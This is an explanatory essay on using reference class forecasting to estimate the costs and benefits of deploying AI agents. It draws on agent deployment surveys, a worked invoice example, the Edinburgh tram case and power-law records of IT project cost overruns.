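# Reference class forecasting for the returns of deploying AI agents

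## Forecasting returns from past cases: the basic ideas

Reference class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from the recorded results of similar past projects (the reference class) instead of from the project's own plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the groundwork in 1979, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use, on the costs of large transport schemes in Britain. The method addresses decisions like introducing AI agents, where a company commits money now for a gain it can only estimate.

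An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. The tools are other programs, such as a database the agent can search or a form it can fill in. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed the builders of 86 more systems. One team's agent prepares the requests that clinicians send to insurers for approval of a treatment. In a fixed order, it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. A language model then scores the confidence of each answer, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. Other teams use agents to help sales staff with customer care or to help engineers sort incidents.

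Most of these systems work under close human supervision. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied chiefly on people to check the output. The data date from April to November 2025, so the step counts are probably out of date, but participants in a later interview study, *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), described similar supervision. In seven of twelve companies, the most advanced use was an assistant for writing and explaining code. In four more, agents had bounded jobs such as code review or log analysis, and people verified the results.

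The builders Pan and colleagues surveyed mainly wanted to save time. Among them, 80% named higher productivity as a reason for building the agent, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and 12% named lower risk.

### The business case and the return

A business case is the document that states a project's expected costs and benefits when managers approve it. *Guidance on Developing Business Cases for Projects and Programmes* (HM Treasury, 2026), the British finance ministry's manual for public bodies, divides it into five parts: the need for the project, the costs and benefits of the alternatives, the contracts with suppliers, the funding, and the arrangements for delivery. Companies follow no single template, but a business case for an agent has to cover much the same ground. Its costs are typically model fees, connecting the agent to existing systems, training and maintenance. Its benefits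 are mostly hours of staff time saved, which someone must convert into money.

The return is benefits minus costs, divided by costs, over a stated period. Suppose an agent costs £200,000, all of it in the first year, and brings in £100,000 a year. Over three years the return is (300,000 − 200,000) ÷ 200,000, or 50%. Over one year it is minus 50%, so a return means very little without its period. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, uses the benefit-cost ratio, which is benefits divided by costs (1.5 in the three-year example) and equals the return plus one. It also discounts later years, so that £1,000 of benefit five years away counts as £842 today. For an agent with a life of two or three years, discounting matters much less than estimating the benefit accurately.

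### The chain behind the benefit

Since the agent's main product is time, the yearly benefit is a product of five quantities:

*benefit = number of tasks × share that goes through the agent × net time saved per task × value of an hour × share of freed time that becomes money*

Most of this is standard practice. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) has analysts identify the jobs that an AI tool will affect and the relevant tasks, estimate the hours that staff now spend on those tasks, and value the hours saved at average salaries. The number of tasks is usually the easiest link to estimate, because the company has records of it.

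Staff may not use the tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a 238-physician randomised trial of two AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Physicians who had a scribe used it in only about 30 to 34% of visits, and roughly 15% never used it. A business case that assumed they would use it in every visit would have overestimated use by a factor of three, before any other errors.

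Forecasts of time saved have to subtract the time spent on checking and repair. OpenAI announced that its models could complete a set of professional tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this with the research paper on the same tasks. In that paper, GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, a time saving of 11 to 28%. Lijo counts the minutes the worker spends instructing the agent, waiting and checking, plus the minutes needed for repair multiplied by the probability that the draft is wrong and the check catches it. *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (2026), a planning template, lists minutes of human oversight separately and subtracts them from the gross saving.

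Measured task times leave out the time spent later on errors that the check misses, so a worker who skips the check looks very productive until someone finds the mistakes. The chain above has no term for these errors, but Lijo adds one. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix later (18 ÷ 0.03).

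The value of an hour is normally a salary figure, and the average salary overstates it when the agent mostly relieves the lowest-paid staff. Turning saved hours into money is harder, and business cases can easily leave this step out. An hour that an employee no longer spends on invoices becomes money if the company cuts overtime, hires fewer people or sells something that the employee makes in that hour. Otherwise the company pays the same wages as before. British officials separate cash-releasing benefits, which change a public body's income or spending, from non-cash-releasing ones, such as HM Treasury's example of redeploying existing staff. The UK government thinks AI could save £6.3 billion a year in the civil service, of which £5.2 billion is productivity gain and £1.1 billion is cost reduction, so about 17% of the total would reach a budget. These figures are estimates of potential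 savings, which analysts obtained by having a language model score the tasks in 200,000 job descriptions.

The limited evidence on what happens to freed time suggests that little of it becomes extra output. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI in the past week reported working 3.8% less time as a result, but the correlation between the time a worker saved and the change in that worker's output was 0.008, or almost zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. Both numbers rest on workers' own estimates, and random error in such estimates pulls any correlation towards zero, so the true link may be somewhat stronger. *Copilot* (Civil Service World, 2025) reports that a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the UK trade department saved most users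 time, but the evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity. A person had to direct each Copilot request, and agents may turn more of the saved time into output if they take over whole tasks.

### A small example

Consider a company that receives 100,000 supplier invoices a year. A clerk needs ten minutes to match an invoice to its order. The company plans to have an agent draft the matches. It expects the clerk to check each draft for three minutes and to spend ten minutes repairing one draft in ten, which adds one minute per invoice on average. The expected saving is 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 minutes per invoice. In practice, one draft in four needs repair, so the average repair time rises to 2.5 minutes and the saving falls to 4.5 minutes. The other links also turn out slightly lower than planned.

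| Link | Business case | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices per year | 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.90 |
| Share through the agent | 80% | 64% | 0.80 |
| Net time saved per invoice | 6 min | 4.5 min | 0.75 |
| Value of an hour | £30 | £28.50 | 0.95 |
| Share of freed time that becomes money | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| **Yearly benefit** | **£120,000** | **£49,248** | **0.41** |

No link fell disastrously short, and on average they reached 84% of forecast, but the benefit reached only 41%. The shortfall is smaller when the links offset one another. For example, if clerks use the agent only for the invoices it handles well, the share of invoices it handles falls but the time saved on each one rises. The shortfall is larger when one cause, such as a poor connection to the ordering system, lowers several links at once.

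The last figure in the table is the benefit ratio: the benefit obtained divided by the benefit forecast, where 1 means that the project met its forecast. The cost ratio is the actual cost divided by the forecast cost, and 1 means on budget. Together they turn a forecast return into an actual one:

*1 + actual return = (1 + forecast return) × benefit ratio ÷ cost ratio*

If the invoice agent was expected to cost £60,000 a year, its forecast return was 100%. With a cost ratio of 1.1, it cost £66,000, and its actual return was 2 × 0.41 ÷ 1.1 − 1, or about minus 25%. The 10% cost overrun accounts for little of the shortfall, since the project would still have lost 18% on budget.

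To compute a benefit ratio, a company needs to know what the work required before it deployed the agent, and many companies don't know this. Only 39% of the teams Pan and colleagues surveyed compared their agent with existing software or people doing the job, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

### The inside view and the outside view

Each number in the "business case" column is plausible by itself, and a careful planner could defend it. This forecast takes the inside view because it is made from the details of the project's own plan. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the results of similar past projects. The standard illustration, from Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*, is about a textbook.

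In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long the finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others, how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that, as far as he could remember, the rest had all taken between seven and ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

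The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no one ever used it.

Fox had known the history but had not connected it with the forecast. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute this to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique, which leads people to neglect the statistics of the past. The plan included chapters and a rate of writing but not the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that Kahneman lists among the actual causes of delay. Nobody could have predicted those one by one, but the record of other teams already included such events. The outside view starts from that record and adjusts for what is special about the case, so a slightly weaker team should expect a slightly worse result than is typical of the class.

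The story is weak evidence because it is one case, the record was one man's memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke. It also leaves out something that matters for agents. Fox was asked about completion and duration, and Kahneman reports no figure for how many of the finished curricula schools used. An outside view of time or cost would have missed the worst part of the outcome, a benefit ratio of zero. Investors can apply the same comparison directly to returns. McKinsey Quarterly describes a group that found its median expected return was more than double that of the most similar past investments.

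Forecasts from the inside can be wrong because of optimism bias, a sincere tendency to expect better results than occur, or strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate use of favourable figures to win approval or a sale. Flyvbjerg calls the first self-deception and the second lying, and expects lying to explain more where political and organisational pressure is high. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, add that managers tend to blame bad luck. But luck should produce good surprises about as often as bad ones. The two biases are hard to tell apart from the outside. Microsoft advertised that its scribe saved five minutes per consultation, while a study that Lobentanzer cites measured a saving of about 46 seconds of documentation time per patient. The gap could reflect optimism bias, strategic misrepresentation or, as Lobentanzer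 notes of such claims, a broader definition of the time saved.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by which cases people choose, report or keep, and it can spoil the outside view too. Studying agents that had reached users suited Pan and colleagues' purpose, but a reference class drawn from their sample would contain almost no abandoned projects, as if Fox had remembered only the teams that finished. The Department for Business and Trade reports that about 70% of the participants in its Copilot trial were volunteers, who were probably keener on the tool than their colleagues.

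The obvious reference class for agents is IT projects, because agents are software and because researchers have long records of what IT projects cost and, less often, of what they brought in. Whether this class is the right one depends on whether forecasts for agents err in the same direction as forecasts for IT projects, by the same amount and for the same reasons. If only the direction matches, a manager has grounds to lower the benefit in a business case but no basis for deciding by how much. If the amount matches too, the manager can take the number from the old records. How long that number stays accurate depends on the reasons for the errors. Shortfalls caused by faulty drafts should shrink as models improve, but better models will do much less about shortfalls that arise because the time saved never lowers costs or raises revenue.

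## How reference class forecasting works and how accurate it has been

In the 2006 paper, Flyvbjerg lists three steps for forecasting from the records of past projects. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects similar to the new one, works out the distribution of their results, and then compares the new project with that distribution to find its most likely result.

The reference class has to be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, and each added similarity requirement leaves fewer projects to compare. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, treat 20 to 30 projects as enough to start with. Researchers have records of hundreds of finished roads, but a new technology may have almost no finished projects, which makes it hard to choose a class for AI agents.

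The distribution consists of forecast errors rather than costs. For each finished project, the forecaster divides the actual cost by the forecast cost and subtracts one to get the overrun, which puts a short bypass and a long motorway on the same scale. The overruns are comparable only if all the forecasts come from the same stage of planning and the forecaster removes inflation from the costs.

### Reading an uplift off the distribution

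*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) lists the overruns of 18 road projects, measured from an early estimate with no allowance for risk. From lowest to highest, they are −52%, −47%, −37%, −33%, −32%, −7%, 1%, 1%, 14%, 18%, 29%, 31%, 32%, 43%, 47%, 52%, 62% and 68%.

An uplift is the percentage a planner adds to a cost estimate so that the actual cost has only a chosen probability of exceeding the budget. For a 50% risk, the uplift is the smallest overrun that at least half of the projects stayed within. Nine of the 18 projects stayed within 14%, so the uplift is 14%. For a 20% risk, the uplift must cover at least 80% of the projects. Fifteen of them stayed within 47%, so the uplift is 47%. The published uplifts are slightly lower, at 13% and 44%, because they come from a smoothed curve. With these, a road with an early estimate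 of HK$500 million would get a budget of HK$565 million at a 50% risk (P50) or HK$720 million at a 20% risk (P80).

The uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi produced for the British transport department in 2004 work the same way:

| Class | P50 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads (172 projects) | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail (46 projects) | 40% | 57% | 68% |

Flyvbjerg recommends P50 only to organisations that can accept a high risk or that fund many projects, so that savings on one can pay for overruns on another. For someone with a single project and no further money, he recommends P80 or more. The portfolio advice holds as long as savings and overruns are of similar size. When a few projects overrun enormously, as in IT, the average overrun is well above the median, and a portfolio budgeted at P50 will run short.

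Uplifts also shrink as plans become more definite. In Hong Kong, the P80 uplift fell from 44% at the early estimate to 14% by the time a project was ready for tender. An uplift calculated at one stage is therefore wrong for an estimate made at another.

Comparing the project with its class leaves room for judgment, which can reintroduce bias. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller uplift only to managers with evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues in the class did.

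### Moving an estimate towards the class mean

An uplift raises every estimate in a class by the same percentage, however good or bad the estimate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in 1979 that takes the quality of the estimates into account:

*forecast = class mean + r × (intuitive estimate − class mean)*

The forecast is the class average plus r times the gap between the team's estimate and that average, where r is the correlation between such estimates and actual results in the past. This correlation is 0 if the estimates have carried no information and 1 if they have predicted results perfectly. Suppose a team expects a return of 50% from a project, similar projects have returned 5% on average, and r is 0.3. The forecast is 5 + 0.3 × 45 = 18.5%. It would be 5% if r were 0 and 32% if r were 0.6. The formula counts only part of the gap because an estimate far above the class average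 is partly insight and partly error. Kahneman and Tversky also advised widening the range around the forecast towards the range of the class.

The formula is simple, but to calculate r, a company needs the original estimates and the results of a whole set of past projects, and few companies keep both. The 0.3 in the example is only an illustration.

The formula also corrects too little when estimates across the field are optimistic. It compares the team's 50% estimate with the average result of past projects, which is right only if estimates in the field are correct on average. Suppose the estimates in those projects' business cases averaged 40%. The team's estimate is then only 10 points above the average estimate, and the forecast should be 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8%. The formula also assumes that estimates vary about as much as results do.

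### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts came in October 2004, when the consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Line 2 of a planned tram network in Edinburgh. The planners had a base estimate of £255 million. They added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base:

- P50: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
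- P80: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

By the record of past rail projects, the planners' budget had less than an even chance of being enough.

Arup thought that the corrected figures were probably too low as well, because the uplifts came from budgets set when the decision to build was made, and Line 2 had not yet reached even an outline business case. In later data, the uplift for the worst cases depends heavily on the project's stage. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a study for the British transport department that draws on Flyvbjerg's database, put the P80 uplift for rail at 60% for a full business case, 77% for an outline case and 121% for the earliest stage. At 121%, the P80 figure for Line 2 would have been £564 million. But the same data put the P50 uplift at only 19% at every stage, which gives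 £303 million, less than the planners' own budget of £320 million. The class had grown from 46 rail projects to 355, and whether the planners' budget looks adequate depends on which version one uses.

Nobody can check the £400 million against a final cost, because the scheme changed. In December 2007 the city approved a business case for a line from the airport to Newhaven at £498 million, made up of a £449 million base and £49 million for risk. The planners believed this budget had a 90% chance of being enough. In the 2004 rail class, that level of certainty required an uplift of 68%.

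The planners had reached their figure with a Monte Carlo simulation. Experts list the things that could go wrong and estimate the probability and cost of each, and a computer then draws thousands of random combinations to get a distribution of total cost. The simulation is an inside view because its inputs are the judgments of people close to the project, even though its output looks statistical. The planners decided that their contracts would pass most of the risk to the builders, and dropped the separate uplift for optimism. They defended this by claiming that their risk allowance was larger than the official method would have produced. Flyvbjerg and Budzier redid the calculation for the full scheme and found that the official method gave £72.6 million, compared with the planners' allowance of £51.6 million.

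The planners had also looked at past projects, but the ones they chose were unhelpful. In 2005 they classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a category for which their source had data on three road schemes. In their final business case, they cited seven other light rail systems, none of which had overrun by more than 25%.

The tram overran by 52% in real terms. Measured from the £498 million, its final cost was about £757 million, which is 69% above the base estimate. Even the 2007 base with the P80 uplift (£705 million) would have been too small. But a P80 budget should be exceeded one time in five, and this overrun was not extreme, since only overruns of 143% or more count as outliers among the 63 light rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data.

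### Tests on finished projects

The Edinburgh case shows how planners can avoid the method, but measuring its accuracy takes many projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested their Hong Kong uplifts by leaving out one project at a time, calculating the uplifts from the other 17, and checking whether they would have been enough for the omitted project. The P50 uplift was enough for 9 of the 18 projects and the P80 uplift for 14, close to the targets of 50% and 80%.

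The arithmetic guarantees this result. The P50 of 17 projects is the ninth-lowest value. If the project left out is one of the nine lowest, the ninth of the remaining projects is the tenth of the full list, so the uplift covers the missing project. If it is one of the nine highest, the uplift falls short. Any 18 different numbers would therefore give 9 successes at P50, and also 14 at P80. The test confirms that the calculation was done correctly but cannot show whether the next road will behave like the previous ones.

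Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded road projects that started before 1993, because estimates had improved after Hong Kong introduced a new way of assessing risk that year. Once they counted the contingencies that officials had added under the new procedure, estimates made early in a project tended to be too high.

A better test leaves some projects out of the class and checks the forecasts against them. Bayram and Al-Jibouri used three quarters of 420 public buildings in Turkey to set the uplifts, then tested them on the rest. Reference class forecasting improved on the original estimates, and it was the most accurate of several methods for early estimates based on floor area. Once a detailed design existed, simple regression and a small neural network did better. This is probably the most useful result for anyone planning an agent, since it suggests that reference class forecasting helps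 most when the plan is still vague.

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large transport projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, could therefore examine budgets that officials had set with the method, whereas both of the tests above look back at projects budgeted without it. Park collected 39 British projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% for 50 large public projects in a 2002 review for HM Treasury. The British budgets aimed at P50, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. Park also gathered 68 American projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation and aimed at P70, and only 53% of those stayed within budget.

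The fall in overruns from 38% to 5% overstates the method's effect. The earlier group covered many kinds of public procurement, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads, which overrun less than most. Park could not include cancelled projects. A larger budget also lowers the measured overrun even if costs don't change. The 35 roads ran 4.7% over budget on average. If each budget contained the standard 15% uplift, the roads cost about 20.4% more than their base estimates (1.047 × 1.15), which matches Flyvbjerg's average overrun for roads before the method was introduced. This rough calculation suggests that British planners kept underestimating costs as before and that the uplift covered most of the difference. The method still improved the cost forecasts, but the calculation gives no evidence that road building itself improved.

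Park's figures also support the warning about portfolios. The median British project finished 5% under budget, but the average was 5% over because a few projects overran badly, the worst by 176%.

The comparison with America is the weaker part of the study because the two countries differ in more than their forecasting. After Park adjusted the British budgets to P70, the difference in average overrun was statistically significant across all projects (p = 0.03) but not for roads alone (p = 0.09).

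By contrast, Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, studied the 23.6 billion kroner renewal of Denmark's railway signalling and reports that it failed to meet its objectives even though the planners used reference class forecasting. Themsen concludes that the method does not make estimates more accurate, because a network of people, models and documents shapes each estimate, and the correction becomes another contested influence on it.

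The Edinburgh case is a weak test of accuracy. The method allows for failures at a stated rate, so one failure cannot refute it, and a single case gives no comparison with another method's forecast. The case is a convincing example of how organisations treat an inconvenient number. The planners started from an official uplift of 44%, argued it down to 24% in 2005 and had removed it by 2006.

### Comparisons with other techniques

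In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and called the evidence generally positive but mixed. One of the four reviewers has published with Flyvbjerg, and another has written criticism of the method.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) made the most direct comparison, testing the method against Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, which predicts a project's final cost from the money spent and the work finished so far. According to Oxford Global Projects, the study used data on 56 construction projects and tried four reference classes, ranging from the whole sector to the same company's past projects. The company's own projects gave the most accurate cost forecasts. Reference class forecasting was more accurate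 than the other two methods only when the class was similar enough to the new project, so with a loosely chosen class it may do worse than the simulation it replaces.

Other results in the review are less favourable. In a study of Australian road projects, estimators who modelled the risk of each component from past data did better than those who combined a reference class with a fixed contingency, although the samples were small and differed considerably. For nine American nuclear plants awaiting dismantling, the reference class tended to do better than conventional estimates at high levels of certainty, but conventional estimates sometimes did better at moderate levels. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no pressing reason to adopt the method because existing forecasts were already accurate.

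Combining a reference class with an estimate specific to the project has worked well in the few existing trials. In a study of eight car plants, Bordley merged a reference class with a statistical model of the project, and the merged forecast had a smaller error than either alone. This is consistent with the 1979 formula, which also keeps some of the project's own estimate.

*Reducing risks in megaprojects* (Baerenbold, 2023), an earlier review, presents reference class forecasting as a potential remedy for overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues cite it and several other studies on the main practical obstacle, which is finding a set of similar projects that is both representative and large enough.

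The strongest evidence from outside construction comes from political forecasting. In a study of 399 forecasters, those trained in probabilistic reasoning made more accurate predictions than those who weren't, and the advice to use comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the gain. These were short questions with clear answers, so the result is better evidence for taking an outside view than for any particular size of improvement.

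Only one study in the review directly tests whether accurate forecasts lead to better decisions. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan applied reference class forecasts of cost to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The forecasts would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that turned out to be worth building, and overall the method did not improve the economic performance of the group. A company that applies a standard cut to the projected returns of every agent proposal runs the same risk, because the cut makes all the proposals look worse without showing which ones are good.

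### Objections and replies

Much of the academic dispute is about why costs overrun. The construction researcher Peter Love and colleagues argue that complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error explain overruns better than bias does. They point out that estimators are sometimes pessimistic and that teams, not individuals, usually prepare the estimates for large projects. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) replied that sound data show a systematic bias. In their view, critics reach other conclusions by mixing estimates from different project stages, removing outliers and relying on poor data from consultancies.

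If roads have cost 20% more than planned for decades, a planner can add a 20% uplift to the estimate for a new road without settling what causes the overruns. The cause matters only when conditions change, because the planner then needs to know whether it is still present.

Cantarelli and colleagues also report the objection that past results can measure known risks but not uncertainty about things nobody has encountered before. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record, but expects it to do better than the inside view on most projects.

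A more practical worry is that sponsors who know a reviewer will add 40% can submit a lower base estimate, which would make the old uplift too small. In 2006, Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where deliberate distortion was the main problem, unless governments also punished misleading forecasts and had independent bodies review them. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce deliberate distortion too, provided that an independent agency does the checking. Park reads the British results as support for Kahneman, but British projects had both the uplifts and a central department that enforced them, so the data are not enough to separate their effects.

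Critics also argue that managers will spend a generous budget because it is available. To limit this, the Hong Kong study proposes dividing control of the money. A contract manager could control the first 10% above the base estimate and a project manager the next 10%, while the department would hold a further 20% for the whole portfolio. Half of the projects in the study's sample had underspent their early budgets anyway.

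### What nobody has tested: benefits

Apart from the tests of political forecasters, every accuracy test described here covers forecasts of cost or time. According to Park, HM Treasury requires the method for benefits as well, but the transport department has applied it only to costs. A 2017 review by Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma found no experimental and statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness outside engineering projects. A company that uses it to forecast an AI agent's benefits is therefore relying on the method's logic, without a record of accuracy to support it.

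Oxford Global Projects has compiled some data on the distribution of benefits in the first years of operation, counting passengers for railways and cashable benefits for IT projects. The 132 rail projects attracted 25% fewer passengers than forecast on average. Among the 211 IT projects, the median benefit ratio (actual benefit divided by forecast) was 1, but one project in five got 15% or less of the forecast benefit. The cautious estimate of benefits is a low one, so a company that wants 80% certainty should use P20, not P80. For these IT projects P20 is a benefit ratio of 0.15, which is too low for almost any business case.

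These distributions cover only the second of the three steps. Testing the method would require correcting the benefit forecasts of a separate group of projects and checking whether the corrected figures were closer to the actual results than the original forecasts. This is difficult because there are few records of benefits. The same database has cost overruns for 5,303 IT projects, about 25 times as many as it has for benefits. The organisations that measured their benefits also probably differ from those that never did.

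## Cost records of finished IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) provides the fullest evidence on what IT projects cost. It covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost a total of $56.5 billion. Of these, 4,677 have both an estimate and a final cost, so a cost ratio can be calculated for them.

About half of the data came from the US government. Federal agencies have to report the estimated and actual costs of their IT investments to the White House budget office, and the researchers obtained records of 2,653 projects at 104 agencies through freedom of information requests. The other 2,739 projects came from companies. The researchers approached 367 firms, and 29 agreed to share their data. Some of the 29 were consultancies and software suppliers with records of their clients' projects, so the sample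 covers 872 firms. Each project's cost estimate comes from its final business case and is usually a "most likely" figure with a contingency of no more than 15%.

### The typical project and the average

The median cost ratio was 1.0, and 1,870 of the 4,677 projects (40%) went over budget. The mean ratio was 1.8, an overrun of 80%, because a small number of projects far exceeded their budgets. The highest ratio was 280, for a workflow customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

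Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are far more common than under a normal curve. A normal curve with this mean and the sample's standard deviation of 8.5 would imply that 42% of projects cost less than zero. It would also make a cost of 100 times the estimate practically impossible, yet at least two projects in the data cost more than 200 times theirs.

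The most expensive project cost $8.7 billion, about 15% of the total for the whole dataset. It was a private project, and no private project had an estimate above $216 million, so it apparently cost at least 40 times its estimate.

### The chance of a tenfold cost

Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate. In a power law, each doubling in size cuts the number of cases by the same proportion. The fitted curve is:

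*share of these projects with a cost ratio above x = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3*

Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, 41% (2^−1.3) cost more than four times the estimate, and 41% of those cost more than eight times. This percentage is the same at each doubling, whereas under a normal distribution it would fall toward zero.

Of the projects that double their budget, 5^−1.3, or 12.3%, pass ten times the estimate. The chance for a new project therefore also depends on how many projects double. The 2022 paper puts 495 observations in the tail and gives their share as 26.5%, but 495 is only 10.6% of 4,677. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 26.5% is a share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget.

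The clarification does not change the curve, but it affects the probabilities calculated from it. The chance that a project costs more than ten times its estimate is 10.6% × 12.3% = 1.3%, or about one in 77. Treating 26.5% as a share of all projects would give 3.3%, or one in 31. The true chance is probably somewhat above 1.3%, because the projects that cost more than ten times their estimate lie above the fitted curve.

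A small reference class will usually miss these cases. If each project has a 1.3% chance of a tenfold cost, a sample of 30 has a 67% chance of including none. Flyvbjerg and Budzier treated 20 to 30 projects as enough to start with in the Edinburgh inquiry. A class of that size can show what an IT project typically costs, but it gives little information about the worst that could happen.

The power law fits the data fairly well. Two statistical tests did not reject it (p = 0.18 and 0.27), but both rejected the usual alternative, a lognormal distribution (p = 0.02 and 0.03). The tails were also similar for small and large projects and for different kinds of software, and the size of overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years.

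Delays had a much thinner tail among the 962 projects with both planned and actual durations. Of the projects that ran more than 8% late, about a quarter are estimated from the curve to have taken more than twice the planned time, but only 0.6% more than ten times.

### Whether an average exists

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by Flyvbjerg and four colleagues, later compared IT with 22 other kinds of project, including nuclear power, roads and Olympic Games, and found that IT had the fattest tail. The following figures come from a summary by the newsletter writer Percival. The data cover 11,011 projects, of which 5,360 are IT. Only about 41% of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. But 18% of the IT projects went more than 50% over, and those overran by 453% on average.

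These figures are consistent with the older mean. If the other 82% of projects came in on budget on average, the mean ratio would be 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 5.53, or about 1.8.

The 2022 paper's exponent of 2.3 and the 2025 paper's exponent of 0.92 follow different conventions. The 2022 exponent describes the density, which is how thickly projects cluster around each cost ratio. The 2025 exponent describes the share of projects above each cost ratio. This tail exponent is always one lower than the density exponent for the same distribution. The 2022 density exponent of 2.3 is therefore equivalent to the tail exponent of 1.3 in the formula above, which can be compared directly with 0.92.

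The difference between exponents of 1.3 and 0.92 matters because the mean is finite only if the tail exponent is above 1. With an exponent of 1.3, each doubling of the cost ratio leaves 41% as many projects, each about twice as expensive relative to its budget. Each doubling therefore adds about 81% as much to the mean as the one before, and the total is finite. With an exponent of 0.92, each doubling leaves 53% as many projects, so it adds about 6% more than the one before and the total grows without limit.

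No company can spend an infinite amount, so the real average must be finite. In practice, an exponent below 1 means that the average of any sample depends on the worst project in it and tends to rise as the sample grows. The published figures are consistent with this. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported a mean overrun of 27% for 1,471 IT projects, while the mean for 4,677 projects was 80%. The working paper *Double Whammy* (2013) gave a standard deviation of 82 percentage points for a sample with the same 27% mean, compared with about 850 for the larger sample. The samples also came from different sets of organisations, so their size may not explain the whole increase.

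The 2022 paper is inconsistent about whether IT cost overruns have a mean. Flyvbjerg and colleagues first state that the mean can be estimated with the best-fitting curve. Later they conclude that an average overrun for IT projects does not exist, because the tail exponent falls below 1 when they start the curve anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. That range agrees with the 2025 figure. But whether a mean exists depends on the most extreme results, and the exponent rises back above 1 when they start the curve even higher. The best-fitting curve puts only about 27 projects above 18.8 times the estimate, which is too few to establish whether a mean exists.

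The uncertainty also affects the chance of a tenfold cost. If a curve with the 2025 exponent starts at a 50% overrun, the chance is 3.1% instead of 1.3%. The uncertainty also undermines the correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, which moves an estimate towards the class mean and so needs a stable mean. For IT costs, percentiles such as the P50 and P80 are safer because one enormous overrun hardly changes them.

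### Large public projects and the causes of extreme overruns

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), a study supported by the consultancy McKinsey, analysed 1,355 public-sector IT projects. These were much larger, with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than planned. However, 18% went more than 25% over budget, and the typical project in that group overran its budget by 130% and finished 41% late. This sample and the 2022 one both include American federal projects, so they probably overlap, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

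These papers report similar shares of bad projects, but for different sizes of overrun, so a figure such as "one in six" should be quoted with the overrun it refers to. In 2011, the bad projects were one in six, with an average overrun of 200%. In 2012, 18% of projects were more than 25% over budget, and in 2025, 18% were more than 50% over.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg also report that half of all the public projects had lost an average of 75% of their budget over the previous four years. A project that loses three quarters of its budget and delivers a quarter of the system has a cost ratio of 0.25, which looks like a saving. The median of 1.0 may therefore be misleading, because some projects may have stayed on budget by delivering less, in which case their benefits may have fallen short as well.

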